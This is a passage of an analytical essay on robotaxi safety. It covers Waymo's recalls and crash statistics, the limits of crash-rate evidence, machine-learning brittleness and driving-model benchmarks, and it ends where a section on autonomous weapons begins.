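The hand-signal recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at a junction, and it stopped. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car's sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies is not a strong source, but a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, also describes a collision after something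 temporarily obscured an officer.

A crash report that Waymo filed with NHTSA (2026) probably describes the same event. It records an 8 mph collision in May at an Austin junction where police were directing traffic. Nobody reported an injury.

In this crash the car had recognised the officer's signal to wait and obeyed it, but apparently stopped treating the order as in force once a passing lorry hid the officer. A human driver would assume that the officer was still there and still wanted the car to wait. Uber's software in Tempe also lost information it had already detected and still needed, because it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it changed her classification.

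### Why the repairs did not hold

Engineers usually fix a fault by studying the events in which it appeared, changing the software and checking that it now handles those events correctly. But the rule behind the Phoenix closures was to stay off any closed road, and people close roads with ramp signs, cones, barriers, parked trucks, or patrol cars weaving across a moving freeway. Software that learns to respond to signs and cones may still not respond to the patrol cars. Similarly, the first school-bus repair removed one reason for a car to drive on, but the car in Austin in January drove on because an agent told it that the bus had no active signals.

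A more general fix is difficult because driving rules can conflict. If its planner weighs penalties against each other, Waymo could prevent almost every entry into roadworks by making the penalty for passing cones very large. But the car might then brake hard in live traffic because of a single stray cone, or ignore an officer waving it through the closure. Raising one penalty changes its weight relative to all the others. Just 20 considerations form 190 pairs that can conflict, and which one should take priority in each pair may depend on the place. Waymo doesn't publish how its planner works, but by its account, the cars gave too much priority to a legitimate concern in both the school bus and construction zone cases.

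New software can also trigger a conflict that was previously harmless. Waymo's rule about priority vehicles predated the August 2025 release, but cars started driving on to make way for school buses only after that release changed their predictions. Koopman concludes that if the failures around school buses were new that autumn, the millions of miles the fleet had driven on earlier software could not have shown how the new version would behave around them. A new release may also have caused failures in closed lanes. Rivers's list of incidents starts in October, three months after the June repair, so a later release could have undone part of that repair. The public accounts do not show whether this happened or whether the cars met closures that the repair had never covered.

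It also takes a lot of driving to establish that a repair has worked. If a car has an independent probability *p* of illegally passing each stopped school bus it meets, the chance of no violation in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For small *p*, this falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. Waymo would therefore need about 3,000 encounters without a violation to claim, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, that its cars illegally pass fewer than one stopped bus in a thousand. Those encounters would have to be as varied as the ones the cars will have in future. If a later release changed how the cars behaved near buses, many of the encounters would have to be repeated.

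In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the school-bus repair had been adequate. Most of the violations it knew of had happened after the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The period after the repair was much longer than the period before it, so this alone doesn't show that the repair was useless. But Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March. If the violations also stopped then, most of them happened in the four months or so after the repair, which suggests that the repair did little at first and that later changes did more.

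The period without citations is encouraging, though it includes a summer holiday, when few school buses run. Citations also depend on violations being recorded. Austin's buses have cameras that record them automatically, but Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depended on witnesses seeing them.

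## Can a car be safer than human drivers on average and still be brittle?

While Waymo's cars were passing school buses and entering closed lanes, the company was also building a very good crash record. In September 2026 it claimed that its cars were involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026). A fleet can have a low crash rate and still be brittle, because the rate is an average over all the miles it drives, and brittleness concerns the few miles on which something unusual happens.

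### Waymo's figures

Waymo publishes its comparison on a regularly updated website. The figures cover 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The figures include crashes that were other people's fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Reduction |
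|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Air bag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The 95 per cent figure depends on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, or about three instead of 58. With a count that small, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent. Waymo also needs a police report to confirm that an injury was serious, and it marks a case as unknown if it can't get one in time. Three more confirmed cases would still leave a reduction of about 90 per cent.

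Waymo calculates the human crash rates from police-reported crashes and the miles people drive in the same counties. It leaves out freeways, where its mileage is still small, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury crash rate, because NHTSA estimates that people don't report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82.

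Waymo's researchers developed the method in peer-reviewed papers. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), one paper covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes and 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes. A later paper covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Reviewers have checked the method but not the September totals, which come from applying it to nearly five times as many miles.

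Insurance claims, which don't rely on police reports, show a similar result. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers over about 25 million miles. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when the comparison was with people driving recent models, which have better safety features than the average car.

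### An independent comparison

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made their own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a well-known company's name. They answered yes or maybe for only 22 per cent of the crashes.

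Of those crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The study is still a preprint, and its judgements about what people would report are subjective. It also relies on Waymo for the mileage, and its result applies only to Waymo because no other robotaxi company publishes figures detailed enough to use.

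The two comparisons use very different crash rates for human drivers. For San Francisco, IIHS gives 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles and Waymo gives 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for about two of the 6.71. Much of the remaining gap is probably because Waymo weights its figure towards the districts its cars use most, while IIHS averages over the whole urban area. Waymo's choice is reasonable, because crowded streets have more crashes per mile, but the percentage reduction depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo reports a 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco and 71 per cent in Phoenix, though its own injury-crash rate is about the same in both cities.

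Empty cars also lower the injury figures, since the Waymo had nobody inside in 31 of the 64 crashes. Waymo replies that air bags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and air-bag crashes fell by the same 82 per cent as injury crashes. That is a good answer, but it doesn't fully apply to the 95 per cent figure, which counts only serious injuries and deaths.

Cummings says all robotaxi companies depend on remote staff, so she rejects every claim that AI drives better than people. The crash rates still stand, but they measure the combined performance of the cars and the staff who help them. If a blackout left the cars waiting for help, their past crash rate would be a poorer guide to what happened next.

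The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues note that a crash rate below that average doesn't by itself make a car safe, because it compares the car with how people actually drive, not with how well they could. IIHS's president, David Harkey, also qualified his claim in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), calling the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

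### A child in Santa Monica

Waymo also compares its cars with a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the hazard. Engineers reconstruct a single event, put the model driver in the car's place and calculate what would have happened. They can't calculate a crash rate for such a driver, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts of a collision that shows what such a comparison involves. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph past a line of five cars waiting near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old got out of the last car and ran between it and the vehicle in front into the road. The Waymo braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb,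 and reported minor injuries.

The NTSB has not published how far away the car was when the girl came into view, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the distance was six metres and the brakes slow the car at 7 m/s² as soon as they are applied. Software that reacts in 0.3 seconds would hit her at about 5 mph. An attentive person who needs 0.7 seconds would hit her at about 15 mph, because the car would cover most of the six metres before the person braked.

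But the calculation starts the model driver at the same speed as the car. At 12 mph, a driver with the same reaction time could have stopped just short of the girl. The Waymo was well within the 25 mph speed limit where it hit her, but a 15 mph zone ended only about 40 feet before that point and parents were dropping off children, so some careful drivers would have gone more slowly. A comparison that starts when the child appears tests how fast the driver reacts, but not whether the driver anticipated that a child might appear. Anticipation matters more for brittleness, since a driver who slows down when a scene looks uncertain has more time to deal with whatever comes next.

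### Struck from behind

Cummings and her colleague Bauchwitz sorted the automated car crashes reported in California in 2023 into four categories: possible false detections (50 per cent), unexpected actions by others (33 per cent), missed detections (10 per cent) and planning mistakes (7 per cent).

In the largest category of crashes, other vehicles hit the automated cars from behind. Cummings attributes these crashes to phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there and surprises the driver behind. As evidence, she notes that rear-end collisions make up only about 30 per cent of crashes among human drivers. She suggests that shadows and low sun may cause the false detections.

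Phantom braking does happen. NHTSA has investigated it in Teslas, and Uber delayed its test car's emergency braking because of false alarms. But a car that is hit from behind may also have been waiting at a red light or braking for a real pedestrian. Cummings's own label, "possible" false detections, is more cautious than her explanation. An investigator would need the car's log to show an obstacle and its video to show an empty road to confirm a false detection.

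The comparison with human drivers is also weaker than it looks, because it uses the share of crashes in which a car is struck from behind, not how often that happens per mile. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance and are struck from behind in 30 of them. An automated fleet that is struck from behind just as often over the same distance, but avoids 40 of the other 70 crashes, has 60 crashes. The share struck from behind rises from 30% to 50%, even though the automated cars never brake for obstacles that aren't there.

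Waymo's record follows this pattern. Teoh and colleagues judged 64 of its crashes reportable, and 13 of those (20 per cent) were two-vehicle crashes in which the Waymo car was hit from behind. That share is nearly twice the 11 per cent they found for human drivers. Yet per mile, Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40 per cent less often than cars driven by people. The sample is small, so Waymo's true rate could be slightly higher than the human one, but there is no sign that it is much higher.

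These figures don't rule out phantom braking either. In Waymo's own data, front-to-rear injury crashes fell by 48 per cent, much less than the 96 per cent drop at intersections. This may be because a car has little control over the driver behind it, or because abrupt stops cancel some of the benefit of careful driving.

Jang used a language model to sort crash reports from every company that files them, then looked for signs of abrupt braking. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. In rear-end crashes, 52 per cent of the automated cars were stationary at impact, compared with 65 per cent of human-driven ones. Jang finds no evidence here that abrupt braking was causing the crashes. But a car that brakes for an obstacle that isn't there may still be moving when it is hit, so this kind of braking would, if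 anything, reduce the share of cars that were stationary.

The 2023 sample is also out of date. Cruise, which no longer runs robotaxis, was involved in 38 of the driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged reportable that year, and Waymo in 16. The proportion of crashes in which automated cars are struck from behind varies with the period and the way researchers count. Goodall's *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (2021) put it at 73 per cent in earlier Californian records. In the IIHS study, front-to-rear crashes made up only 36 per cent of the 736 crashes, even including those in which the automated car hit the vehicle ahead.

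Some of Cummings's later examples don't fit her categories well. She lists Waymo cars hitting poles and driving into floodwater as missed detections, but Waymo reported that its software had detected the pole in Phoenix and the water in San Antonio.

### What no deaths would prove

Fatal crashes are so rare that even tens of millions of miles are too few to estimate their rate well. The calculation is the same as for stopped school buses, with miles in place of encounters. If a fleet has driven *N* miles without a fatal crash, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its fatal crash rate is below about 3/*N* per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

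Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. Waymo's record was therefore consistent with any rate from zero to nearly three times the human rate. A fleet with the human rate would have had about a one in three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

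Waymo would have needed to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it was safer than those drivers. Against the national rate, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, it would have needed about 210 to 270 million. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, made the same kind of calculation in 2016 and concluded that test driving would take hundreds of millions of miles, according to the study's abstract as quoted in *AI vs. Human Drivers*.

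Waymo has now driven that far, but we can apply the rule of three to all 271 million miles only if we know that nobody died. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries and says it hasn't driven enough to report deaths separately. With one fatal crash, the 3 in the formula would become about 4.7.

The sharp fall in serious injuries is indirect evidence that deaths have fallen too, since many of the same crashes cause both. Waymo also simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But human drivers had caused these crashes, so simulating them can't reveal the new kinds of crash that software might cause, such as a car pulling over with someone trapped underneath.

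### Two fleets with the same crash rate

Even a precisely measured crash rate would not show how much of the risk comes from hazards the engineers have never seen. Koopman argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that the world may contain so many kinds of rare surprises that companies can't make a car safe just by driving it and fixing each failure. Statisticians call such a distribution of events heavy-tailed, meaning that each kind is very rare but together they make up much of the risk.

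In an invented example, two fleets each have 10 dangerous failures per million miles. One fleet's failures come from a few common hazards, and the other's come from many rare ones. Whenever a fleet meets a hazard, its engineers fix that fault completely and permanently.

| | Few common hazards | Many rare hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Types of hazard | 10 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each type | 1 per million miles | 1 per 10 billion miles |
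| Failures per million miles at the start | 10 | 10 |
| Failures during the first 10 million miles | about 10 | about 100 |
| Original risk left afterwards | 0.005% | 99.9% |

If a hazard occurs *p* times per mile on average, the chance that a fleet hasn't met it after *N* miles is e^(−*pN*). After 10 million miles, that chance is about 1 in 22,000 for a hazard that occurs once per million miles, but a fleet will almost certainly not have met one that occurs once per 10 billion miles. If a fleet faced 100,000 hazards that rare, all equally dangerous, it would meet about 100 of them in that distance. Successful repairs for those 100 would remove only 0.1 per cent of the total risk. Engineers would need nearly seven billion miles to remove half of it.

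At first, nobody could distinguish the two fleets by their crash rates. The types of failure would distinguish them, because the first fleet would soon stop failing while the second would keep failing in new ways. Sorting failures into types is difficult in practice. One person might count every school-bus incident as the same type, while another might separate a bus at a driveway from a bus on a wide road. Real repairs are also less reliable than in the example, as Waymo's repeated trouble with school buses and closed lanes shows.

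The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because a good repair can cover hazards that the fleet hasn't met. A car that learns to stop for one oddly shaped trailer may also stop for others. Suppose each repair in the second fleet fixes 100 related types of hazard at once. After 10 million miles, the engineers would have removed about 10 per cent of the risk instead of 0.1 per cent. After 271 million miles, the distance Waymo has driven, they would have removed 93 per cent instead of less than 3 per cent. Whether experience makes a fleet safe therefore depends largely on how well each repair generalises, which the crash rate doesn't measure.

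In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares rare crashes to lottery jackpots. Someone who studied a million tickets would probably never see a jackpot, but the jackpot still matters. He thinks companies have to find enough of the rare hazards, though not all of them, for people to accept the remaining risk. He thinks that is at least a decade away, if it is possible at all.

In the meantime, he argues, robotaxis depend on remote staff to deal with what the software hasn't learned. This could work even for a hazard nobody has met before, because the car only has to recognise that it is uncertain, stop somewhere safe and ask for help. But Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in these situations, so the car may drive on without asking.

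### When the conditions change

Waymo argues that its cars now drive so much that they regularly meet difficult situations, such as pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars, and that its crash rates couldn't be so low if they handled these badly. This is largely right, because a crash rate includes the harm from every surprise in the miles it covers. If next month's driving has the same streets and about as many surprises as last year's, the rate is a good forecast, even if the cars are brittle.

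But a good average can hide very bad performance in rare conditions. Suppose that a car has a tenth of the human crash rate in ordinary conditions and 50 times the human rate in unusual ones. To keep the sum simple, suppose also that people crash equally often in both. If unusual conditions make up a share *w* of the miles, the car's crash rate relative to people's is

0.1 × (1 − *w*) + 50 × *w*.

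With *w* at 0.1 per cent, this comes to 0.15, so the car has 85 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers. If *w* rises to 2 per cent, the result is 1.10, and the same car with the same software has 10 per cent more crashes. These figures are invented, and nothing suggests that Waymo's cars are 50 times worse than people in any condition. But Waymo's overall crash rate wouldn't rule that out if the condition were rare enough.

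The share of unusual conditions changes whenever a company moves to a new city or a new kind of road. Waymo acknowledges that the cities in its comparison get no appreciable snow, so neither its figures nor the human ones include driving in snow. The figures also exclude freeways, where closed lanes led California to bar Waymo's driverless cars. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised a similar concern, since the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

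Software updates can also make earlier miles a poor guide to how safe the current software is. The school-bus failures suggested this, and Koopman (2025) argues the same about crash statistics in general in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo averages all its releases together because splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare. This makes sense for measuring the service's overall benefit, but a fault introduced last month would barely change an average that covers several years.

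Some failures would not appear in the crash rate. The 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November 2026 caused no collisions or injuries, according to Waymo's account in Rivers, and neither did most of the school-bus violations. To judge how well the cars cope with closed lanes, we would need to know how many they met and how many they handled properly, as with the buses and the floods. Anyone who cites a good safety average in defence of a weapon that will operate somewhere new would need similar counts.

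## Do the crashes show a limit of machine learning or poor engineering?

A crash count doesn't show why each car failed, and the reasons matter for predicting the next failure. If the cars crashed because learned software cannot handle unfamiliar scenes, every machine that depends on such software shares the weakness. But a more careful company could build a safer machine from the same technology if the crashes came from avoidable mistakes.

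### The cases side by side

In this table, "foreseeable" means designers could have expected this kind of situation, not the exact events. "Not public" means nobody has published enough information to tell.

| Case | What was unusual | What failed | Learned or handwritten? | Foreseeable? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Florida, 2016 and 2019 | Trailer across the road | Perception | Camera detection probably learned; rule that sensors must agree handwritten | Yes | Stricter checks on the driver |
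| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Person wheeling a bicycle across the road | Perception, prediction, braking | Labels probably learned; other rules handwritten | Yes | New rules and software, second operator |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Person thrown into the lane, then trapped | Perception, response to the collision | Recognition probably learned; pull-over rule probably handwritten | Yes, a trapped person | Software recall |
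| Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | Truck towed backwards at an angle | Prediction | Not public | Arguable | New software |
| Waymo, pole, 2024 | Very little | Estimate of damage | Not public | Yes | New software and map |
| Waymo, gates and chains | Thin barriers | Not public | Not public | Yes | New software |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025–26 | Very little | Prediction and priorities; once, a remote agent's answer | Not public | Yes | New priorities; passes continued for a time |
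| Waymo, flood, 2026 | Deep water on a fast road | Decision after detection | Not public | Yes | Restrictions; any later change not public |
| Waymo, closed lanes, 2026 | Closures in many forms | Recognition, priorities or both | Not public | Yes | New software; failures recurred |
| Waymo, police officer, 2026 | Officer briefly out of view | Apparently, memory of an order | Not public | Yes | Recall |

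The column showing whether the failed part was learned or handwritten would help most in answering this question, but it is blank for every Waymo case. Waymo reports what its cars did wrong but not how it built the part that failed. When it blames a "priority", for example, it could mean a rule somebody wrote or a penalty that engineers tuned on examples. The Uber entry is fuller because the NTSB obtained the company's design rules as well as its logs.

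Even a complete column would not settle the question, because handwritten rules can be brittle too. Uber's rule that bicycles travel along the lane held for nearly every bicycle, but not for the one Elaine Herzberg was pushing. Conversely, a learned part may fail only because its makers left out pictures they could easily have collected.

The evidence on whether the failures could have been foreseen is much clearer. In October 2025, Waymo researchers published a collection of difficult driving clips and the criteria they had used to find them (Xu, Lin and colleagues, *WOD-E2E*, 2025). The criteria included flooded roads, closures for construction and people in uniform directing traffic. Waymo's cars failed at all three in 2026. People at the company had certainly thought of these situations, though this doesn't show that the engineers responsible for the taxis had neglected them.

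Cummings (2026) is more forgiving on this point in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*. She writes that designers had anticipated missed detections and planning mistakes, but learned of the more common problems (false detections and other people's unexpected actions) only once the cars were on real roads. That may excuse the first developers, but it is a weaker excuse for those who came later, since Uber had already designed its braking around false alarms by 2018.

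### Patterns without reasons

Cummings's explanation is that neural networks recognise patterns, which resembles reasoning but isn't the same, and that they generalise badly when a scene is uncertain. In her 2021 article, she says she thinks they lack the human ability to combine bottom-up information from the senses with top-down expectations that fill the gaps. For example, a driver who sees a few centimetres of lane marking poking out of the snow infers the rest of the line.

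She sorts driving tasks into four levels of rising uncertainty. Staying in a lane is a skill, and stopping at a stop sign means applying a rule. Recognising a stop sign behind leaves takes knowledge, and making sense of several contradictory signs takes expertise. She argues that machine learning does well at skills and gets worse as the task demands more top-down reasoning.

The police officer in Austin and the patrol cars weaving across a freeway fit this account well. In Austin, a driver had to infer that someone out of sight still wanted the traffic to wait. The school buses fit it badly, because a rule can cover a flashing bus with its stop arm out, much as it can a stop sign. In January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for such a bus and sent the right query about it. The Uber crash fits in part, since the software never settled on a classification for Herzberg, but people had written the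 rules that discarded her earlier positions and delayed braking.

Cummings also makes the stronger claim that these networks cannot reason about causes. The crashes cannot test this, because a network without that ability may make the same mistake as one that has seen too few examples, and the crash log looks the same in either case.

One technical feature that makes her argument more precise is that a classifier has a fixed list of categories. The NTSB lists Uber's categories as vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other", and a person pushing a bicycle has something in common with at least two of them.

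The other is that a network's confidence can stay high when it meets something unfamiliar. Many classifiers give each category a raw score *z* and turn the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

probability of category *i* = e^(*z*ᵢ) / (sum of e^(*z*) over all categories).

Suppose an ordinary bicycle scores 4 for "bicycle" and 1 each for "vehicle" and "pedestrian". The formula gives "bicycle" a probability of 91 per cent. Now suppose a shopping trolley, which the network has never seen, scores −6 for "bicycle" and −9 for each of the others. It resembles none of the categories, yet the formula again gives "bicycle" 91 per cent, because only the differences between the scores count. Some detectors avoid this by scoring each category separately, so they can reject all of them. But they may then draw no box around the trolley and so miss it.

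Engineers can add a check for out-of-distribution inputs. One method measures how far the network's internal description of an image lies from its descriptions of the training images. Another trains several networks and treats disagreement between them as a warning; Xu and colleagues cite a project that does this for planned paths. Both help, but networks trained on the same data may make the same mistake. These checks also detect unfamiliarity rather than danger, so they may flag a harmless lorry with strange paintwork and miss deep brown water, which can look a lot like an ordinary wet road.

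A car can also respond to an object without identifying it. Cruise's software was no longer identifying the woman as a pedestrian, but 0.41 seconds before the impact it detected that the car was about to hit "occupied space", which it treated as containing a person. Uber's designers had made the opposite choice for unidentified objects.

### What to do when the car is unsure

Those choices are Koopman's main concern. He expects cars to keep meeting situations that no designer thought of, so he wants them to do little harm when they fail to recognise something. Cruise staff called the San Francisco crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" when they first analysed it. Koopman replies that it is quite foreseeable that a car will hit a pedestrian and throw them into another lane. He wants software to allow for people it has lost track of, and he thinks Cruise could have kept safety drivers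 in its cars while the technology was still developing. Cruise had a warning less than seven weeks before the crash, when one of its robotaxis failed to give way to a fire engine that had its lights and siren on, and the two collided. The state responded by limiting how many cars Cruise could run.

Koopman's approach fits nearly every case in the table, perhaps too easily, because after a crash one can nearly always name a precaution that would have prevented it. He is most persuasive where the precaution had few drawbacks and would have covered many situations, such as staying still after hitting somebody. The engineers are harder to blame where the precaution causes other problems, as when a car set to brake more readily also brakes for more false alarms.

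As a made-up example, suppose a car's software examines a million shapes in or near its path, of which 100 are real obstacles. The software gives each shape a danger score from 0 to 1, and engineers choose the score above which the car brakes hard.

| Car brakes above a score of | Obstacles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 5,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 prevents 15 misses and adds 190 false alarms. That is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 13 times as much harm as a false alarm. Lowering it further to 0.1 prevents only four more misses and adds 4,800 false alarms, so a miss would have to do more than 1,200 times as much harm to justify it.

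But instead of either braking hard or carrying on, a car could slow gently for scores between 0.1 and 0.5. If slowing gently for no reason does a hundredth of the harm of braking hard for no reason, the ratio of 1,200 drops to 12, provided that slowing gently is enough to avoid those four obstacles. Waymo's June 2026 update applied this idea by making cars slow down when they detect a possible construction zone.

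Better recognition improves every row. A network that was better at telling obstacles from harmless shapes might raise 200 false alarms instead of 5,000 while missing one obstacle. Engineers choose the threshold and how the car responds, but the quality of the learned score limits their options. A single crash can therefore show both a weakness in machine learning and a bad design decision.

### Managing a system that will make mistakes

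In its Tempe report, the NTSB treated recognition errors as expected. It wrote that a system under development, especially one that relies on machine learning, will have faults, and it asked what Uber had done to keep those faults from hurting anyone. It judged Uber against the safety management system used in aviation, which has four parts: a safety policy, risk assessment, continual checks that the safeguards work, and company-wide training in the policy. It found Uber deficient in all four.

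The report says in one place that Uber's operators met jaywalkers "routinely" and in another that they did so "occasionally". On this view, either would have been reason enough to prepare for them. Improving a safety culture also takes time. Uber began letting any employee report a concern and ask for testing to stop, but it expected a full safety management system to take four to five years to put in place.

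The NTSB's explanation also fits Cruise, whose executives kept the fleet running after engineers had asked whether to ground it. It fits Waymo less clearly, because the company acted on the day of the San Antonio flood and twice took action over closed lanes, yet its cars kept entering closed lanes. Either Waymo's risk management has gaps that outsiders cannot see, or good management is not enough when closures take so many forms. The NTSB has not yet published its conclusions about Waymo.

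Although Cummings has doubts about neural networks, she partly agrees with the NTSB. In 2021 she argued that companies were mistaking impressive demonstrations for proof that a product was ready. More recently she has blamed competition for slow and uneven learning, since robotaxi companies don't share what they learn from their crashes, whereas the airline industry shared accident reports when it introduced automation in the 1990s.

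For the Uber and Cruise crashes, the evidence points to both a limit of machine learning and poor engineering. The systems made recognition errors, and decisions by designers and managers turned those errors into a death and a severe injury. Different decisions would have helped even with the same neural networks.

### More data and better models

Developers tend to see such failures as temporary. Cummings reports that when leaves hide a sign, many engineers say they just need more examples of hidden signs. She compares this to plugging a dyke with a finger, because every new sensor or condition requires more data. The developers' best reply is that large models may not need an example of everything. A vision-language model trained on huge numbers of images and texts might have learned what a flood or a police officer is before it is trained on any driving videos. If so, it could supply some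 of the top-down reasoning that Cummings finds missing.

Researchers have tested such models on Waymo's collection of 4,021 rare scenes, each a 20-second clip. The models are end-to-end systems, which turn camera images and the car's recent movements directly into a path for the next five seconds. To choose the clips, Xu and colleagues developed an automatic filter, which kept 0.1 per cent of the driving in a trial on 6.4 million miles. Human reviewers then reduced that to 0.03 per cent.

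Human raters had marked three possible paths for each clip from 0 to 10. They took off two points for an unsafe or illegal move or a late reaction, and one for needless braking or poor progress. A model's path earns the mark of a rated path if it stays close to it. For a car travelling above about 25 mph, that means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds. Beyond that margin the mark *s* falls to

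*s* × 0.1^(*d* − 1),

where *d* is the error divided by the margin. A path 1.5 metres to one side of a perfect 10 therefore gets only 3.2 at that moment. The test repeats the comparison at five seconds with wider margins, averages the two results, and raises any final score below 4 to 4.

*DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares its models with earlier ones. The last column covers clips that researchers hand-picked as especially challenging.

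| Model | Vision-language model? | Overall score | Challenging clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.54 | 6.67 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.56 | 6.94 |
| UniPlan | No | 7.78 | 6.65 |
| Poutine | Yes | 7.99 | 6.89 |
| RAP | No | 8.04 | 7.20 |
| DriveMA, smaller version | Yes | 8.06 | 7.25 |
| DriveMA, larger version | Yes | 8.08 | 7.17 |

Some of the evidence favours the developers. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) describes the model that won Waymo's 2025 challenge. It also reports results on the validation clips, a separate set for which Waymo has published the marks. Two general vision-language models with no driving training scored 5.4 and 5.6 on these clips. An early version of Poutine scored 8.12, almost the same as the path the recorded car actually took (8.13). A version trained only on driving in Japan, where traffic keeps to the left, still scored 7.74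 on these American clips. This is real generalisation, of a kind that Cummings's account would not lead us to expect.

The evidence that reasoning helps is weaker. Poutine scored 8.08 when it wrote out its reasoning before choosing a path, slightly less than when it didn't. Training on written explanations raised its score from 7.94 to 8.12, so language seems to have helped more in training than during driving. RAP, which isn't a vision-language model, came within 0.04 of the best overall score. The larger DriveMA did worse than the smaller one on the challenging clips, so increasing a model's size isn't enough by itself either.

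A model's stated decisions also do not always match its driving. Before its final stage of training, DriveMA once output a decision to accelerate at a green light but planned a path along which the car would barely move. Its stated decisions agreed with its planned paths 91 per cent of the time. In the final stage, Zheng and colleagues rewarded agreement directly and raised the rate to 99 per cent, though they measured agreement in the same way as they rewarded it. An investigator who relied on such a model's explanation of a crash could be misled.

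### What the scores leave out

A model can average near 8 and still make serious mistakes. If it scored 8.5 on eight clips and 4 on a ninth, its average would be exactly 8.0. No score goes below 4, so a path into a wall lowers the average no more than a harmless path that the raters hadn't considered. The recorded car's score of 8.13 is also a modest target. Rowe and colleagues call it expert driving, but the clips mix human and automated driving.

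The test is also easier than real driving in two ways. Raters were told to choose a moment when the recorded car had already begun to respond, and the models receive data on that car's last few seconds of movement. A model may therefore receive data showing that the car is braking without having detected the hazard. Nothing in the clip reacts to the path the model proposes, so a small error cannot grow into a worse one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the second limitation and explain that simulating the sensors realistically would have taken too much computing power.

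Most importantly, the researchers searched mostly for rare events they could already describe, such as cyclists losing control or animals in the road. A high score shows that a model copes with known kinds of rare scenes, but Koopman worries about the kinds that nobody has thought to search for. Even among the known kinds, very difficult scenes are scarce in such collections. *nuReasoning* (2026) rated some 20,000 clips of rare driving scenes for difficulty, and only 0.4 per cent, or about 80 clips, scored 9 or 10 out of 10.

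### The software in the cars that failed

It would help to know whether the cars that failed in 2026 ran models like these. Waymo's researchers have published an end-to-end driving model called EMMA, built on Google's Gemini, but the taxis don't necessarily use it. In Waymo's account of the school buses, a new way of predicting intentions upset an older order of priorities, which suggests that the software has at least some separate parts. Waymo's recall filings describe what the cars did wrong but don't identify the model responsible.

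Tesla relies more on end-to-end networks, so its crashes would be the most direct evidence about the newer designs. The crashes in glare, fog and dust that led to a federal investigation suggest that a large network doesn't make up for a poor view of the road. But because Tesla withheld descriptions of the Cybercab test-fleet crashes, outsiders can't tell whether the software failed to detect something or detected it and responded badly.

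## Does the argument from car crashes to autonomous weapons hold?

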